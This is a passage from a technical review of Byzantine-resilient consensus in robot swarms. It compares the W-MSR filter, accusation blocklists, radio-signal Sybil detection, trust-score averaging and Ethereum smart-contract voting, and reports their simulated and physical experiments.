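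### Teams that cannot meet the condition

*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) covers how to build robust networks with fewer links. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) presents BP-MSR, an algorithm that combines bootstrap percolation with an MSR filter. When the network is not robust enough for all the honest followers to reach agreement, BP-MSR still guarantees it for some of them. A team could then let part of the group move beyond the robust core, if its task does not require everyone to agree.

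Every controller described above needs a value of F before the robots start moving. Setting F too high forces the robots to crowd together for protection they do not need. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* criticizes graph-based methods for relying on a known number of attackers and requiring a dense network. It argues that these methods focus on how robots process the data they exchange and neglect what robots can learn through their physical hardware, for example from the radio signals that carry the messages.

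## Identifying liars without a blockchain: accusations and radio signals

A W-MSR robot never works out which of its neighbours is lying, so a liar that stays plausible keeps its influence for as long as the swarm runs. If the honest robots could identify the liars, they could ignore them for good and use everything the others report. Some researchers try to do this without a shared ledger by having robots accuse each other when a report contradicts what they observe. Others have the robots examine the radio signals that carry the messages.

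### From observation to accusation

Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, propose the Decentralized Blocklist Protocol. Before the mission, a trusted authority gives each robot an identity, which the robot uses to sign its messages. When an honest robot observes something that contradicts another robot's report, it broadcasts a signed accusation that contains only the other robot's name. Honest robots pass on every accusation they receive, so accusations flood through the network.

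The grounds for an accusation depend on the task. In target tracking, robots follow a moving target that only nearby robots can see, and those that see it broadcast its position and the time. A robot that receives such a report accuses the sender in any of four situations:

- The reported position is too far away for the message to have arrived so soon.
- The receiver is close enough that it should see the target itself, but it does not.
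- The receiver sees the target somewhere it could not have reached since the report.
- Two reports from the same sender imply that the target moved faster than its top speed.

These rules check a report against physical limits rather than against what most robots say, so a single robot in the right place can expose a lie.

### Blocking robots in pairs

Liars can make accusations too, so a robot that hears "robot 3 accuses robot 6" cannot tell which of them is lying. Wardega and colleagues assume that accusations are sound, meaning that an honest robot accuses only Byzantine ones. At least one of the two robots in every accusation is therefore a liar.

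Each robot therefore treats an accusation as a link between two robots, regardless of which one accused the other. It looks for the largest set of links in which no robot appears twice, called a maximum matching, and blocks both robots in each link. The other robots then ignore the blocked robots' observations.

Each pair contains at least one liar, so F liars can appear in at most F pairs, and the swarm blocks at most F honest robots. A liar that accuses ten honest robots creates ten links, but the matching can use only one of them because they all share the liar.

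Wardega and colleagues illustrate the rule with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, of which 1 and 6 report false sightings. Robot 0 goes to the place robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses it. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. Robot 3 sees the real target and accuses both liars. The algorithm pairs 3 with 6 and 0 with 1, so the swarm blocks both liars but also honest robots 0 and 3. Those two still follow the target and forward messages, but the others now need a sighting from robot 2, 4 or 5. Pairing 0 with 1 and 5 with 6 would have left robot 3 trusted, but both matchings have two pairs, and the rule does not rank one above the other.

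The swarm can block every liar only if every group of k liars has accusation links with at least k different honest robots, a requirement known as Hall's marriage condition. If only one honest robot exposes two liars, the matching can pair it with just one of them. The swarm then blocks the honest robot and continues to trust the other liar. If a second honest robot accuses either liar, the swarm blocks both liars.

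When the condition holds, the swarm blocks exactly one honest robot per liar. In a swarm of 24 with seven liars, it blocks seven of the 17 honest robots, leaving ten as trusted sources. The honest robots must therefore outnumber the liars for any trusted source to remain.

### The network it needs

Liars may refuse to forward accusations, so messages must still be able to reach every honest robot if any F robots are removed. In a fixed network, this requires a connectivity of F + 1. In a moving swarm, the links may appear at different times, provided that robots repeat each message often enough. No robots join or leave, so the number of possible accusations is finite. Eventually all honest robots hold the same accusations, run the same algorithm and obtain the same blocklist.

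Wardega and colleagues compare this with a connectivity of 2F + 1 for W-MSR. But that is not always enough for W-MSR, which stalled with F = 2 in the eight-robot network described earlier, although the network's connectivity is 5. The same network would deliver every accusation even with three liars. With accusations, the robots also do not have to choose F in advance, and one trusted observer is enough to spread news through the swarm, whereas under W-MSR at least F + 1 honest robots must observe a change before the others accept it.

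If the network splits, robots in different parts may hold different blocklists. A robot still blocks every liar if the accusations it has heard satisfy Hall's condition, but it and its peers may block different honest robots. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about consensus methods that depend on robots staying well connected to honest ones, and note that malicious robots can worsen the problem by concentrating on particular neighbourhoods.

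### Three simulated tasks

Wardega and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated wheeled robots with a radio range of 4 metres and a camera range of about 0.9 metres. In target tracking, the Byzantine robots spread out and reported the target about 0.4 metres from themselves, on the side facing away from the centre, to pull the swarm apart. In time synchronization, half of the honest robots were "anchors" with access to an accurate clock, and the Byzantine robots broadcast times 1,000 steps ahead. In localization, robots estimated their positions from the broadcasts of 80 honest anchors that knew their own positions, while Byzantine robots posed as anchors and broadcast positions up to 20 metres off in each direction.

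| Task | Honest and Byzantine robots | With the blocklist | With W-MSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target tracking | 200 and 100 | Almost no error once every liar was blocked | F = 100: news of the target did not spread. F = 15: some robots tracked it, others stayed misled |
| Time synchronization | 100 and 45 | Errors of 1,000 steps until about step 400, then normal | F = 45: clocks did not update. F = 10: clocks settled between the true and false times |
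| Localization | 120 and 50 | Errors near 20 metres at first, then low | No comparison, since the task does not use averaging |

For target tracking, Wardega and colleagues give both step 200 and step 400 as the time by which the swarm had blocked every liar. They graph the W-MSR results without giving average errors, and for only two values of F per task. The higher value is the total number of attackers, but W-MSR only has to cover the attackers within range of each honest robot, so a value between the two might have worked better.

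The blocklist gives little protection before it is complete. In time synchronization, a robot adopts the latest time it hears, so one false report puts its clock 1,000 steps ahead. The blocklist can also exclude many honest robots. Only anchors make accusations in this task, so if the liars accuse nobody, the matching must pair each of the 45 liars with a different anchor, and only five of the 50 anchors remain trusted.

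### Lies that nobody can observe

All three tasks suit the protocol because a false report conflicts with something another robot can check. In the collective sensing task, no robot sees the tiles another has crossed. A robot that claims 0% white on a floor that is 25% white will eventually look suspicious, but one that claims 23% may not. A rule strict enough to catch the second liar would also accuse honest robots whose estimates are just as far off.

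False accusations between honest robots break the protocol's main guarantee. The matching may pair the accuser with the accused, and the swarm then blocks two honest robots and no liar. A robot whose camera has failed counts as Byzantine, so its false accusations do no more harm than a liar's. But a healthy robot can also make a false accusation when another robot blocks its view of a target. Wardega and colleagues leave this problem to future work. It also arose in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), where robots vote on a blockchain to expel suspects. The detection rule flagged honest robots as well as Byzantine ones as the honest robots' estimates converged.

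### Recognizing a transmitter by its signal

The blocklist protocol relies on its central authority to prevent Sybil attacks, but distributing keys is harder when robots come and go. Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, detect false identities from the Wi-Fi signal instead. They consider drones that serve ground robots, which report their own positions. One ground robot might invent several others nearby to draw the drones towards itself.

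A Wi-Fi signal reaches the drone directly and by reflecting off walls and objects. The drone measures how much power arrives from each direction. The profile might have one peak at 40 degrees for the direct path and another at 60 degrees for a reflection. Messages sent from the same antenna produce the same peaks, even if they carry different sender names.

Measuring the direction of a radio signal normally takes a large array of antennas. Gil and colleagues mount two antennas 20 centimetres apart on the drone, which spins on the spot. Software combines the measurements from successive orientations as if they came from a large array. The calculation uses the ratio of the signals at the two antennas, so the transmission power cancels out, and an attacker can't disguise false identities by transmitting at a different power for each one.

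The drone then gives each robot i a confidence score between 0 and 1:

confidence(i) = honesty(i) × Πⱼ (1 − similarity(i, j)), multiplied over all other robots j

The honesty term is close to 1 if the profile has a peak in the direction of the position the robot claims. The similarity term is close to 1 if the peaks of two robots' profiles coincide. Both allow for noise, which Gil and colleagues estimate shifts the peaks by about 0.7 degrees in their set-up. If one robot invents six identities, all six share a profile, so they score close to 0. An honest robot at its reported position, with its own profile, scores close to 1.

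### Tests with drones and ground robots

Gil and colleagues tested the method indoors with two quadcopters and ten ground robots. The drone classed any identity with a score below 0.5 as false. The researchers compared the results with a simpler method that looks only for identities with similar signal strength.

| Attacker | False identities detected | Honest robots flagged | False identities detected by signal strength | Honest robots flagged by signal strength |
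|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

They then used the scores in two tasks. In the first, two drones positioned themselves near the ground robots. An attack displaced the drones by 3.77 metres on average without protection, and by 0.02 metres when the drones weighted each robot by its score. In the second, a delivery task, a drone flew 41.8 metres on average when it visited every reported position, 20.9 metres with the signal-strength method, and 12.1 metres with the direction profiles. A drone that knew which robots were honest would have flown 10.9 metres.

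Reflections help the method tell robots apart. In a chamber that absorbs reflections, an honest robot exactly in line with the attacker had the same single peak and received a low score, though a separation of 3 degrees was enough to distinguish them. In an ordinary room, the method distinguished the two even when they were in line.

The experiments assume that each attacker has a single antenna and that the drones themselves are honest. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) objects that methods that passively observe signals need bulky multi-antenna equipment. It proposes attaching small tags to the robot. The tags take turns reflecting incoming signals, which produces a pattern specific to the sender's location. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that noisy signals can support only probabilistic guarantees.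 It proposes a method that considers types of robot instead of counting identities. Copies of an existing robot all share its digital signature, so they add nothing.

### Adding up weak evidence

A single radio measurement can be wrong. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, show how robots that average their values can use many unreliable measurements. Each time robot i receives a message from neighbour j, it also obtains a trust score αᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The score must average more than 1/2 for honest neighbours and less than 1/2 for malicious ones, but any single score may point the wrong way. The robot keeps a running total:

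βᵢⱼ(t) = Σₖ (αᵢⱼ(k) − 1/2), summed over k = 0, …, t

It trusts neighbour j while this total is zero or more. Trusted neighbours get equal positive weights in the average and all others get zero.

Suppose the scores average 0.55 for honest robots and 0.45 for malicious ones. Each message moves the total by only 0.05 on average, but the steps accumulate in one direction while the random errors partly cancel. If the average is a margin m from 1/2, the probability of a wrong classification after n messages is at most

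e^(−2nm²)

With m = 0.05, this limit is 61% after 100 messages and 0.7% after 1,000. It holds even for very erratic scores. For the moderately noisy scores in one of Yemini and colleagues' simulations, a normal approximation gives an error of about 1.5% after 25 messages and less than one in 100,000 after 100.

The number of liars does not affect this calculation, because a robot judges each neighbour on separate evidence rather than by a vote. The limits shrink so fast that their sum over all time is finite, so with probability 1 each robot makes only finitely many mistakes. After the last mistake, the honest robots give the liars no weight and average among themselves. Yemini and colleagues prove that they then agree, however many liars there are, provided that the honest robots form a connected network on their own.

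### How far the result can deviate

Malicious robots can still influence the values before the honest robots identify them. They can even push the agreement outside the honest range, which W-MSR would prevent. Yemini and colleagues therefore let the robots collect trust scores for T₀ steps before they start averaging. If L honest and M malicious robots hold values between −η and η, then with probability at least 1 − δ the result differs from what the honest robots would have reached alone by at most

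Δ = (2ηL/δ) × [2(L + M) + M/κ] × e^(−2m²T₀) / (1 − e^(−2m²))

Here κ is a parameter that limits the weight of any one neighbour to 1/κ, and both kinds of robot have the same margin m. (The printed theorem has half this constant in its main term, but the proof requires the constant given here.) Doubling the number of liars at most doubles Δ, while each further step of observation reduces it by a constant factor. When m = 0.05, observing for 139 more steps offsets a doubling of the number of liars.

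The bound is very conservative. Yemini and colleagues simulated 15 honest robots and up to 30 malicious ones, each linked to every honest robot, with η = 5, κ = 10 and a margin of 0.05. To guarantee a deviation of at most 0.1 with 95% probability against 30 malicious robots, the formula requires about 4,000 steps of observation. With a margin of 0.2, it would require about 220. In the simulations, the deviation was negligible after 150 steps, both when the malicious robots always sent the extreme value 5 and when they stayed close to the honest average and gradually shifted it. Under the classical limit, the same network could have tolerated at most two malicious robots.

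These simulations used randomly drawn trust scores instead of measuring radio signals, and the theory assumes that the scores are independent. Yemini and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail if the robots and their surroundings are completely still. A misleading reflection would then produce the same error every time, so further measurements would not correct it.

### Starting sooner, and attackers that change

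Waiting delays the whole swarm, and the robots may not know how long to wait. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, robots start averaging immediately but hold on to their initial values while they are unsure whom to trust:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ(t) xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ(t)) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(t) xⱼ(t)

The parameter λ(t), between 0 and 1, represents the robot's uncertainty. If a robot started at 10 and the average of its own value and its trusted neighbours' values is 50, it moves to 14 when λ is 0.9 and to 46 when λ is 0.1. Early mistakes about trust therefore have little effect. Waiting for T₀ steps is the special case in which λ is 1 until T₀ and 0 afterwards.

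The running total is also slow to reflect a change in a robot's behaviour. Suppose an attacker takes over a robot after 1,000 honest messages. If the robot's scores averaged 0.55 until then, its total is about 50, and at an average of 0.45 the total would take about 1,000 more messages to fall back to zero. Yemini and colleagues' model excludes this case, because each neighbour's scores follow the same distribution throughout. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, which Gil and Nedić also worked on, addresses attacks that vary over time.

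### An honest signal with a false reading

Radio profiles provide evidence about who sent a message and from where, but not about whether its contents are true. If a robot with a faulty sensor uses its own name and reports its true position, its profile is unique and it passes both of Gil and colleagues' checks. Its scores average more than 1/2, so the condition in Yemini and colleagues' theorem fails and its neighbours keep trusting it. In the corridor example, a single attacker that broadcasts a value of 100 metres under its own name would again pull the other three to 100 metres, because the protocol uses plain averaging among trusted robots.

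Yemini and colleagues' theorem holds for trust scores from any source, as long as the scores have the required averages, and they mention cameras, lidar and radar as possible sources. A camera might show that a robot is not where it claims to be, or that a path it reported as blocked is clear. The receiver would need a second measurement of the same place to check a reading that only the sender could have taken.

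## The first blockchain trials in simulation, 2018 and 2020

Castelló Ferrer (2016), in *The blockchain*, proposed that the robots in a swarm maintain a shared blockchain and exchange signed messages through it. To hold a vote, a robot would create one address for each option, and each of the other robots would send a token to the address of its choice. Every robot could then check the result by reading the balances.

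*Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) presented the first working version, built in a simulator. In 2020, Strobel and colleagues compared a second version with linear averaging and W-MSR in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*. Later experiments used physical robots and replaced proof-of-work but kept the basic design, in which a smart contract collects the robots' reports and decides which to accept.

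### Voting on the commoner colour

In the 2018 study, 20 simulated robots roamed a 2-by-2-metre floor of 400 black and white tiles and had to agree on which colour was more common. The correct answer was always white. Each robot held an "opinion", the colour it currently voted for. Half started with white and half with black. Two robots could communicate if they were within 50 centimetres of each other and no other robot stood between them.

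The voting method came from earlier work by Valentini and colleagues. A robot first explores for about 10 seconds and records what share of its readings match its opinion, which becomes its quality estimate. It then broadcasts its opinion for a while and listens to its neighbours during the last three seconds. From the last two opinions it has heard, it chooses its next opinion by one of three rules:

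- **Voter model:** adopt the opinion of a random neighbour.
- **Majority voting:** adopt the commonest opinion among the neighbours' and its own.
- **Direct comparison:** pick a random neighbour and adopt its opinion if that neighbour has the higher quality estimate.

Under the voter model and majority voting, robots broadcast longer when their quality estimate is higher. On a floor that is 66% white, a robot with the opinion "white" broadcasts for 6.6 seconds on average and a robot with the opinion "black" for 3.4 seconds, so other robots receive "white" more often. Under direct comparison, broadcasting time does not depend on quality, and robots send their quality estimates along with their opinions.

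The Byzantine robots always voted black and claimed a quality of 100%, but otherwise followed the protocol. Under the voter model and majority voting, this claim also let them broadcast for 10 seconds on average, longer than honest robots usually did.

### How the contract recorded and screened votes

In the blockchain version, the robots explored in the same way but sent their votes to a smart contract. Under the voter model and majority voting, a robot sent one vote every half second while it was broadcasting. On the 66% white floor, a robot that favoured white sent about 13 votes, and one that favoured black sent about 7. Under direct comparison, each robot sent a single vote with its quality estimate.

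Each robot now requested its next opinion from the contract instead of choosing one itself. The contract drew two recorded opinions pseudo-randomly, applied the voting rule and stored the result next to the robot's public key. The robot could not explore again until some robot had mined its request into a block.

The chain often forked, which could make votes disappear, so the contract drew opinions only from a block that already had six confirmations. A new block took about 17 seconds, so those opinions were typically more than a minute and a half old.

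The contract ignored a vote in any of these cases:

- The robot had not requested a new opinion within the last 25 blocks.
- The robot had used up its allowance since its last request, which was 50 votes, or one under direct comparison.
- The robot's opinion rested on a block that did not match the contract's version of the chain.

An honest robot that had lost contact with the swarm could also fail these checks, so the contract did not penalize failures. If a vote passed all three checks but named a different colour from the one stored for that robot, the contract blacklisted the robot and ignored it for the rest of the run. Honest robots always voted for their stored opinion, so the contract never blacklisted one by mistake. It caught a Byzantine robot when the robot voted black after the contract had assigned it the opinion "white".

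This check compares a vote only with the record, not with the floor. A Byzantine robot could avoid the blacklist by voting black whenever its stored opinion was black and sending nothing when it was white, since its votes would never contradict the record. Strobel and colleagues did not simulate this strategy.

### Results with up to nine Byzantine robots

Strobel and colleagues measured the exit probability (the share of runs that ended in agreement on white) and how long the correct runs took. They ran each setting 40 times without Byzantine robots and 50 times with them.

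Without Byzantine robots, the contract worked about as well as direct voting in most cases. With direct comparison, the contract led to the right colour in every run when black tiles made up at most 44% of the floor, and in about 80% of runs when they made up 48%. The contract took longer than direct comparison between neighbours, partly because the robots had to wait for blocks. The voter model was less accurate with the contract than without it at almost every level of difficulty.

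The floor was 34% black in the tests with Byzantine robots. Under the ordinary voter model and majority voting, a few Byzantine robots pushed the exit probability well below one half. With the contract, the exit probability stayed above one half under both rules for almost every number of Byzantine robots from zero to nine.

The contract gave little protection under direct comparison, where the exit probability fell similarly with and without it. Under this rule, a robot changes its opinion only if the other robot has a higher quality estimate. The Byzantine robots claimed 100%, which no estimate can exceed, so their stored opinion stayed black. Their votes always matched that opinion and therefore did not trigger blacklisting.

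The decision times are harder to compare. Under the ordinary voter model and majority voting, so few runs succeeded that the average time comes from only a handful of runs or cannot be calculated. Ordinary direct comparison was especially slow with three to five Byzantine robots, which misled only some of the honest robots. With the contract, direct comparison was fast and became faster as Byzantine robots were added, but this counts only the runs that reached the right answer.

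The rule for stopping runs also makes these results look better than they would be in practice. Because the Byzantine robots never change their opinion, Strobel and colleagues stopped each run as soon as all the honest robots first agreed, which only an observer who knows which robots are honest can do. They note that without this rule, the ordinary methods would always have ended on black when Byzantine robots were present.

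The honest robots' starting opinions also became more favourable as the number of Byzantine robots rose. Ten honest robots always started with white, so with nine Byzantine robots only one honest robot had to switch from black. Strobel and colleagues use this to explain why the exit probability rose slightly at nine. It probably helped at lower numbers too, since with five Byzantine robots, ten honest robots started with white and five with black.

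### Three ways to estimate the share of white tiles

The 2020 study again used 20 robots, with the same floor size and communication range, but the robots had to estimate the share of white tiles. Every 45 seconds, each robot calculated the share of white among the tiles it had sampled in that period. Strobel and colleagues compared three ways of combining these readings.

With the linear protocol, a robot averages its new reading with the latest estimates it has received from its neighbours:

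eᵢ(m) = (rᵢ(m) + Σⱼ eⱼ(m−1)) / (|Nᵢ| + 1)

Here eᵢ(m) is robot i's estimate after period m, rᵢ(m) is its new reading, and the sum runs over its |Nᵢ| neighbours. Standard linear averaging uses the robot's own previous value instead of rᵢ(m). Because honest robots keep adding real measurements, a Byzantine robot that always sends 0% lowers their estimates but does not reduce them to zero.

The second protocol applies W-MSR's filter with F = 2 before taking this average. The filter compares the neighbours' estimates with the robot's new reading. Strobel and colleagues call this protocol W-MSR, but the theorems of LeBlanc and colleagues do not strictly apply to it, because those theorems assume that each robot starts with one value and carries its own result into the next step.

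In the third protocol, robots send their readings to a smart contract and must deposit 40 ether, Ethereum's currency, with each one. They start with no ether and earn 5 for each block they mine. The swarm mined about one block per second, so a robot needed about 160 seconds on average to earn its first deposit.

When the contract has received 20 readings, it processes them as one round. It accepts all readings in the first round and takes their mean as its estimate. In later rounds, it accepts only readings less than 20 percentage points from the current estimate, and updates the estimate to the mean of all readings accepted so far. It then divides the round's 800 ether equally among the robots whose readings it accepted. If it accepts 15 of the 20 readings, each of those 15 robots gets back 53.3 ether and the other five lose their deposits.

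### Accuracy and time under attack

Each test included 40 runs per setting. The true share of white was 75%, except in the test without Byzantine robots, where it varied from 0% to 100%. Byzantine robots always reported 0% white. Runs lasted 1,000 seconds unless the robots had to stop by themselves. Strobel and colleagues present most results as graphs and give few exact figures.

| Test | Linear protocol | W-MSR filter, F = 2 | Smart contract |
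|---|---|---|---|
| No Byzantine robots | Mean error below 8 points | Mean error below 8 points | Mean error below 8 points, slightly more variable |
| Up to 7 Byzantine robots, tiles mixed | Error rises steeply | Copes with a few, then error rises quickly beyond three | Largely unaffected |
| Up to 7 Byzantine robots, colours on separate sides | Best without Byzantine robots, then error rises steeply | Error starts near 10 points, copes with a few | Error roughly constant |
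| Robots run until they agree | Fastest without Byzantine robots | Slower without Byzantine robots | Slower without Byzantine robots, mean error about 20 points with seven |
| Sybil attack | Fails with one attacker | Fails with one attacker | Remains accurate |

With the linear protocol and mixed tiles, a single Byzantine robot added more than 10 points to the honest robots' error in the median run. Under the contract, a few Byzantine robots sometimes reduced the error. The contract tended to overestimate the share of white tiles because its filter also removed some honest readings, and the Byzantine robots' false zeros partly cancelled this bias.

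Separating the colours made the task harder for both filters. An honest robot that spent a whole period on the black side reported 0%, as a Byzantine robot did. The contract rejected its reading and kept its deposit, although the robot had measured correctly.

In the test where the robots ran until they agreed, the contract announced agreement once its estimate changed by less than 2 points from one round to the next. With more Byzantine robots, agreement took slightly longer and the error grew. The contract's rules may explain why the error reached about 20 points. If seven of the first 20 readings are 0% and the other 13 are 75%, the first estimate is 48.75%. The contract then accepts only readings between 28.75% and 68.75%, so it rejects both the false zeros and honest readings of 75%. Real readings vary, so some honest ones fall within this range and gradually raise the estimate. But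 the estimate may rise by less than 2 points in a round, and the contract then announces agreement while the estimate is still far too low.

The same problem arises whenever at least six of the first 20 readings are false zeros. The median of those readings would still have been an honest value. Strobel and colleagues deliberately chose a very simple filter and note that a contract could run a better one. They also note that the contract might reject every new reading and never correct its estimate if all the colours on the floor were suddenly swapped.

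Under this contract, a moderately false report could do more lasting damage than a report of 0%, which Strobel and colleagues call the worst case because it is furthest from the truth. If seven of the 20 robots always reported 19 percentage points less than the current estimate, the contract would accept every one of their readings and pay them a share of the deposits. If the honest robots reported 75% and every robot contributed equally, the estimate would settle at about 65%. W-MSR allows the same kind of steering. The study did not test this attack.

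### The Sybil attack

In the last test, every Byzantine robot created a new identity each second and used it to send another report of 0% white. This got around a limit in the linear protocol and W-MSR, under which a robot accepts only one message per sender in each 45-second period. One robot could therefore pose as 45 robots in a single period.

Each honest robot kept only the latest 19 messages it received, enough for one from every other robot in the swarm. An attacker that stayed within range for 19 consecutive seconds could replace all of them with its own.

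If this happens to an honest robot whose own reading is 75%, the linear protocol averages that reading with 19 zeros and gives 3.75%. The W-MSR filter discards two of the zeros and averages the reading with the other 17, which gives 4.2%. Raising F doesn't solve the problem, because a filter that can discard 19 false values would also discard every honest value in a swarm of this size. In the simulations, both protocols had large errors as soon as one robot carried out the attack.

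New identities don't help an attacker against the contract, because each one starts without any ether and cannot pay a deposit. An attacker could divide its own ether among them, but it could still pay for only the same number of readings. The contract also ignores identities when it looks for outliers. Strobel and colleagues therefore had each attacker in this case send as many transactions as it could under its own name, instead of creating new identities.

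The deposits kept that number small. A robot with a twentieth of the swarm's computing power mines about 50 blocks in 1,000 seconds and earns 250 ether, which pays for six readings if the contract rejects them all. An honest robot usually gets its deposit back with a small profit and can keep reporting. The deposit matters most in the first round, when the contract accepts every reading. If robots could submit readings for free, one attacker could send all 20 and set the first estimate to 0%.

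This defence ties a robot's influence to its computing power, through the ether it can mine. All the simulated robots had equal processors, so none could mine much more than its share. An attacker with a faster computer could earn more ether and pay for more false readings.

A list of approved public keys would also have stopped the attack on the linear protocol and W-MSR, since robots could have ignored messages from any other key. Strobel and colleagues rejected this because someone has to draw up the list before the mission, which creates a single point of failure and prevents new robots from joining later. The test therefore shows that costly messages can protect an open swarm from invented identities, but not that averaging between neighbours must fail in a swarm that knows its members or can recognize false identities from their radio signals.

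### Whether the comparison was fair

The simulated swarm never met the network condition that W-MSR requires. To guarantee agreement with two malicious robots (F = 2), the network must be (3, 3)-robust, which requires at least four neighbours per robot. The simulated robots had 2.4 on average, and the swarm was almost always split into separate groups. With F = 2, a robot that has heard from only two others usually discards both values and uses only its own reading.

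The robots stored messages while they moved, so over 45 seconds they may have heard from more than 2.4 others. As with SW-MSR, the links made over a longer period could together have formed a robust network, but Strobel and colleagues do not report whether they did. They acknowledge that W-MSR assumes a suitable network and argue that robots in a swarm often cannot maintain one. The simulation supports this practical objection but does not test W-MSR under the conditions its guarantee requires.

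The tests also included more malicious robots than the chosen F. With F = 2, W-MSR is guaranteed to tolerate seven malicious robots only if no honest robot has more than two of them as neighbours. With F = 7, each robot would need at least 14 neighbours. Strobel and colleagues chose the contract's deposit and its 20-point threshold after a pilot experiment, but they report W-MSR results for only one value of F.

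The robots had the same sensors and radio range under every protocol, but the contract gave them more information. Under the linear protocol and W-MSR, a robot used its latest reading and its neighbours' latest estimates. Under the contract, robots relayed one another's signed readings through the swarm, and the estimate used every reading accepted since the start. The chain held about 350 transactions after 1,000 seconds. Pooling readings from all 20 robots reduces one lying robot's share of the values to about a twentieth, compared with a third in a group of three.

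Part of the contract's advantage may therefore come from relaying and storing readings, which does not require a blockchain. The study did not include a method in which robots spread signed readings through the swarm and each robot calculates a median from those it has received. Comparing the contract with this method could separate the two effects, although the method would still need some protection against false identities, and robots with different sets of readings would get slightly different results.

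The main measure of error also favoured the contract. At the end of each run, Strobel and colleagues compared the estimate of one randomly chosen robot, which could be Byzantine, with the true share. Under the linear protocol and W-MSR, a Byzantine robot's estimate was always 0%, an error of 75 points. With seven Byzantine robots among 20, the mean error would be about 26 points even if every honest robot had the exact answer. With the contract, a Byzantine robot held the same chain as the others, so its copy gave the common estimate.

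They justify this choice by noting that rescuers might recover only one robot and not know whether it is honest. A shared record does help in that case, but the resulting measure is a poor guide to how well the honest robots agree. A separate measure, which Strobel and colleagues call "harm", includes only the honest robots' errors and so better shows how far an attack misled them.

The definition of agreement differed as well. For the linear protocol and W-MSR, the study required all robots, including the Byzantine ones, to hold nearly the same value. Under this definition, a robot that always sends 0% prevents agreement on any other value. Strobel and colleagues therefore timed these protocols only in runs without Byzantine robots. W-MSR's guarantee covers agreement among the honest robots, and the study could have timed that instead, as the 2018 study did for its voting rules.

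### What the simulator left untested

In both studies, the robots existed only in a simulator, while a computer cluster ran a real copy of the Ethereum software for each of them. In the 2020 study, each copy had a 2.0-gigahertz processor core and 1.8 gigabytes of memory, and two copies were connected when their robots came within 50 centimetres of each other. This setup tested the contracts and how the chain handles separated groups, but not radio interference or whether a small robot can mine while it also drives, senses and runs on a battery. Strobel and colleagues mention preliminary tests on physical robots in which mining used little power, but do not present the results.

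The attacks were also limited to false votes or readings. The Byzantine robots otherwise followed the protocol, so they did not attack the blockchain itself by trying to withhold other robots' transactions or replace the chain with their own. Replacing the chain may not be hard under proof-of-work, since one powerful computer could outpace a whole swarm of small robots.

Even without faster computers, attackers could benefit when the swarm splits up. Suppose 15 honest robots work in five separate groups of three while five malicious robots stay together, all with equal processors. The malicious group has only a quarter of the total computing power, but its chain grows faster than any honest group's. If the groups stay apart for long enough, the malicious chain is likely to be the longest when they meet, and the honest robots will adopt it. Strobel and colleagues identify such clusters as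 a threat and suggest using a flocking algorithm to keep the swarm connected. W-MSR also needs this kind of control over the robots' movement.

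## A token economy on 24 physical robots, 2023

In the 2020 simulations, robots earned the money for their deposits by mining, so an attacker with a faster computer could pay for more false readings. Strobel and colleagues removed this advantage in 2023, when they moved the collective sensing task to physical robots. The smart contract now issued the money as tokens, and the robots added blocks by proof-of-authority instead of mining. As before, a robot lost its deposit if the contract rejected its report, so a robot that kept sending false reports would run out of tokens.

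The robots were Pi-pucks, wheeled robots about 7 centimetres wide, each with a single-board computer that ran the Ethereum software. They exchanged blocks over Wi-Fi. Because Wi-Fi reaches several metres, each robot accepted connections only from robots that its short-range sensors detected within about 10 centimetres. Strobel and colleagues chose this limit to keep out remote attackers and preserve the local communication typical of swarms.

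The limit also made the network sparse. In a swarm of 24, a robot was connected to 0.91 others on average. With eight robots in the same arena, the average was 0.24, so a robot usually had no connection.

### How the contract turns reports into an estimate

Before each run, a host computer checked which robots were switched on and gave them all the same first block. This block contained the smart contract and the list of robots allowed to add blocks, which was the whole swarm. The host then took no part until it collected the logs at the end. During the run, the robots and the contract went through these steps:

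1. Each robot registers its public address with the contract, which counts the registrations to obtain the swarm size, N.
2. When the chain reaches blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and each later power of two, every robot can claim 20 tokens. Strobel and colleagues call this a universal basic income, because honest and Byzantine robots receive the same amount.
3. As soon as a robot has 40 tokens, it sends the contract its current estimate of the share of white tiles and stakes the 40 tokens on it.
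4. When the contract has received N reports, it closes the round. In the first round, it takes the mean of all the reports as the swarm's estimate. In later rounds, it rejects reports that differ from the current estimate by more than a threshold, which the paper gives as 20 percentage points, and uses the rest to update the mean.
5. The contract refunds the 40 tokens for each accepted report and divides the stakes of the rejected reports equally among the robots whose reports it accepted.
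6. The contract announces agreement once there have been at least three rounds and the estimate has changed by less than 0.2 percentage points since the previous one. The run ends when every robot has received this signal.

In the paper's example, 16 robots each send a report and stake 40 tokens, for a total of 640. The contract accepts 13 reports and rejects three. It divides the 120 tokens staked on the rejected reports equally among the other 13 robots, so each gets its 40 tokens back plus a bonus of about 9.2.

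A robot with no accepted reports receives only the basic income. It needs two payments for each report, so it can report after blocks 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512. At the fastest permitted rate of one block every 15 seconds, those blocks arrive after 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 8 minutes, 32 minutes and just over two hours.

Honest robots can report more and more often. The contract gives the stakes that Byzantine robots lose to robots whose reports it accepts, so over time nearly all the basic income ends up with the honest robots. They can stake the same tokens again as soon as the contract refunds them. The increase in their reporting rate slows because the total token supply grows by the same amount each time the chain doubles in length.

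The test for agreement was ten times as strict as in 2020, so the contract was less likely to signal agreement while its estimate was still rising.

### Taking turns to seal blocks

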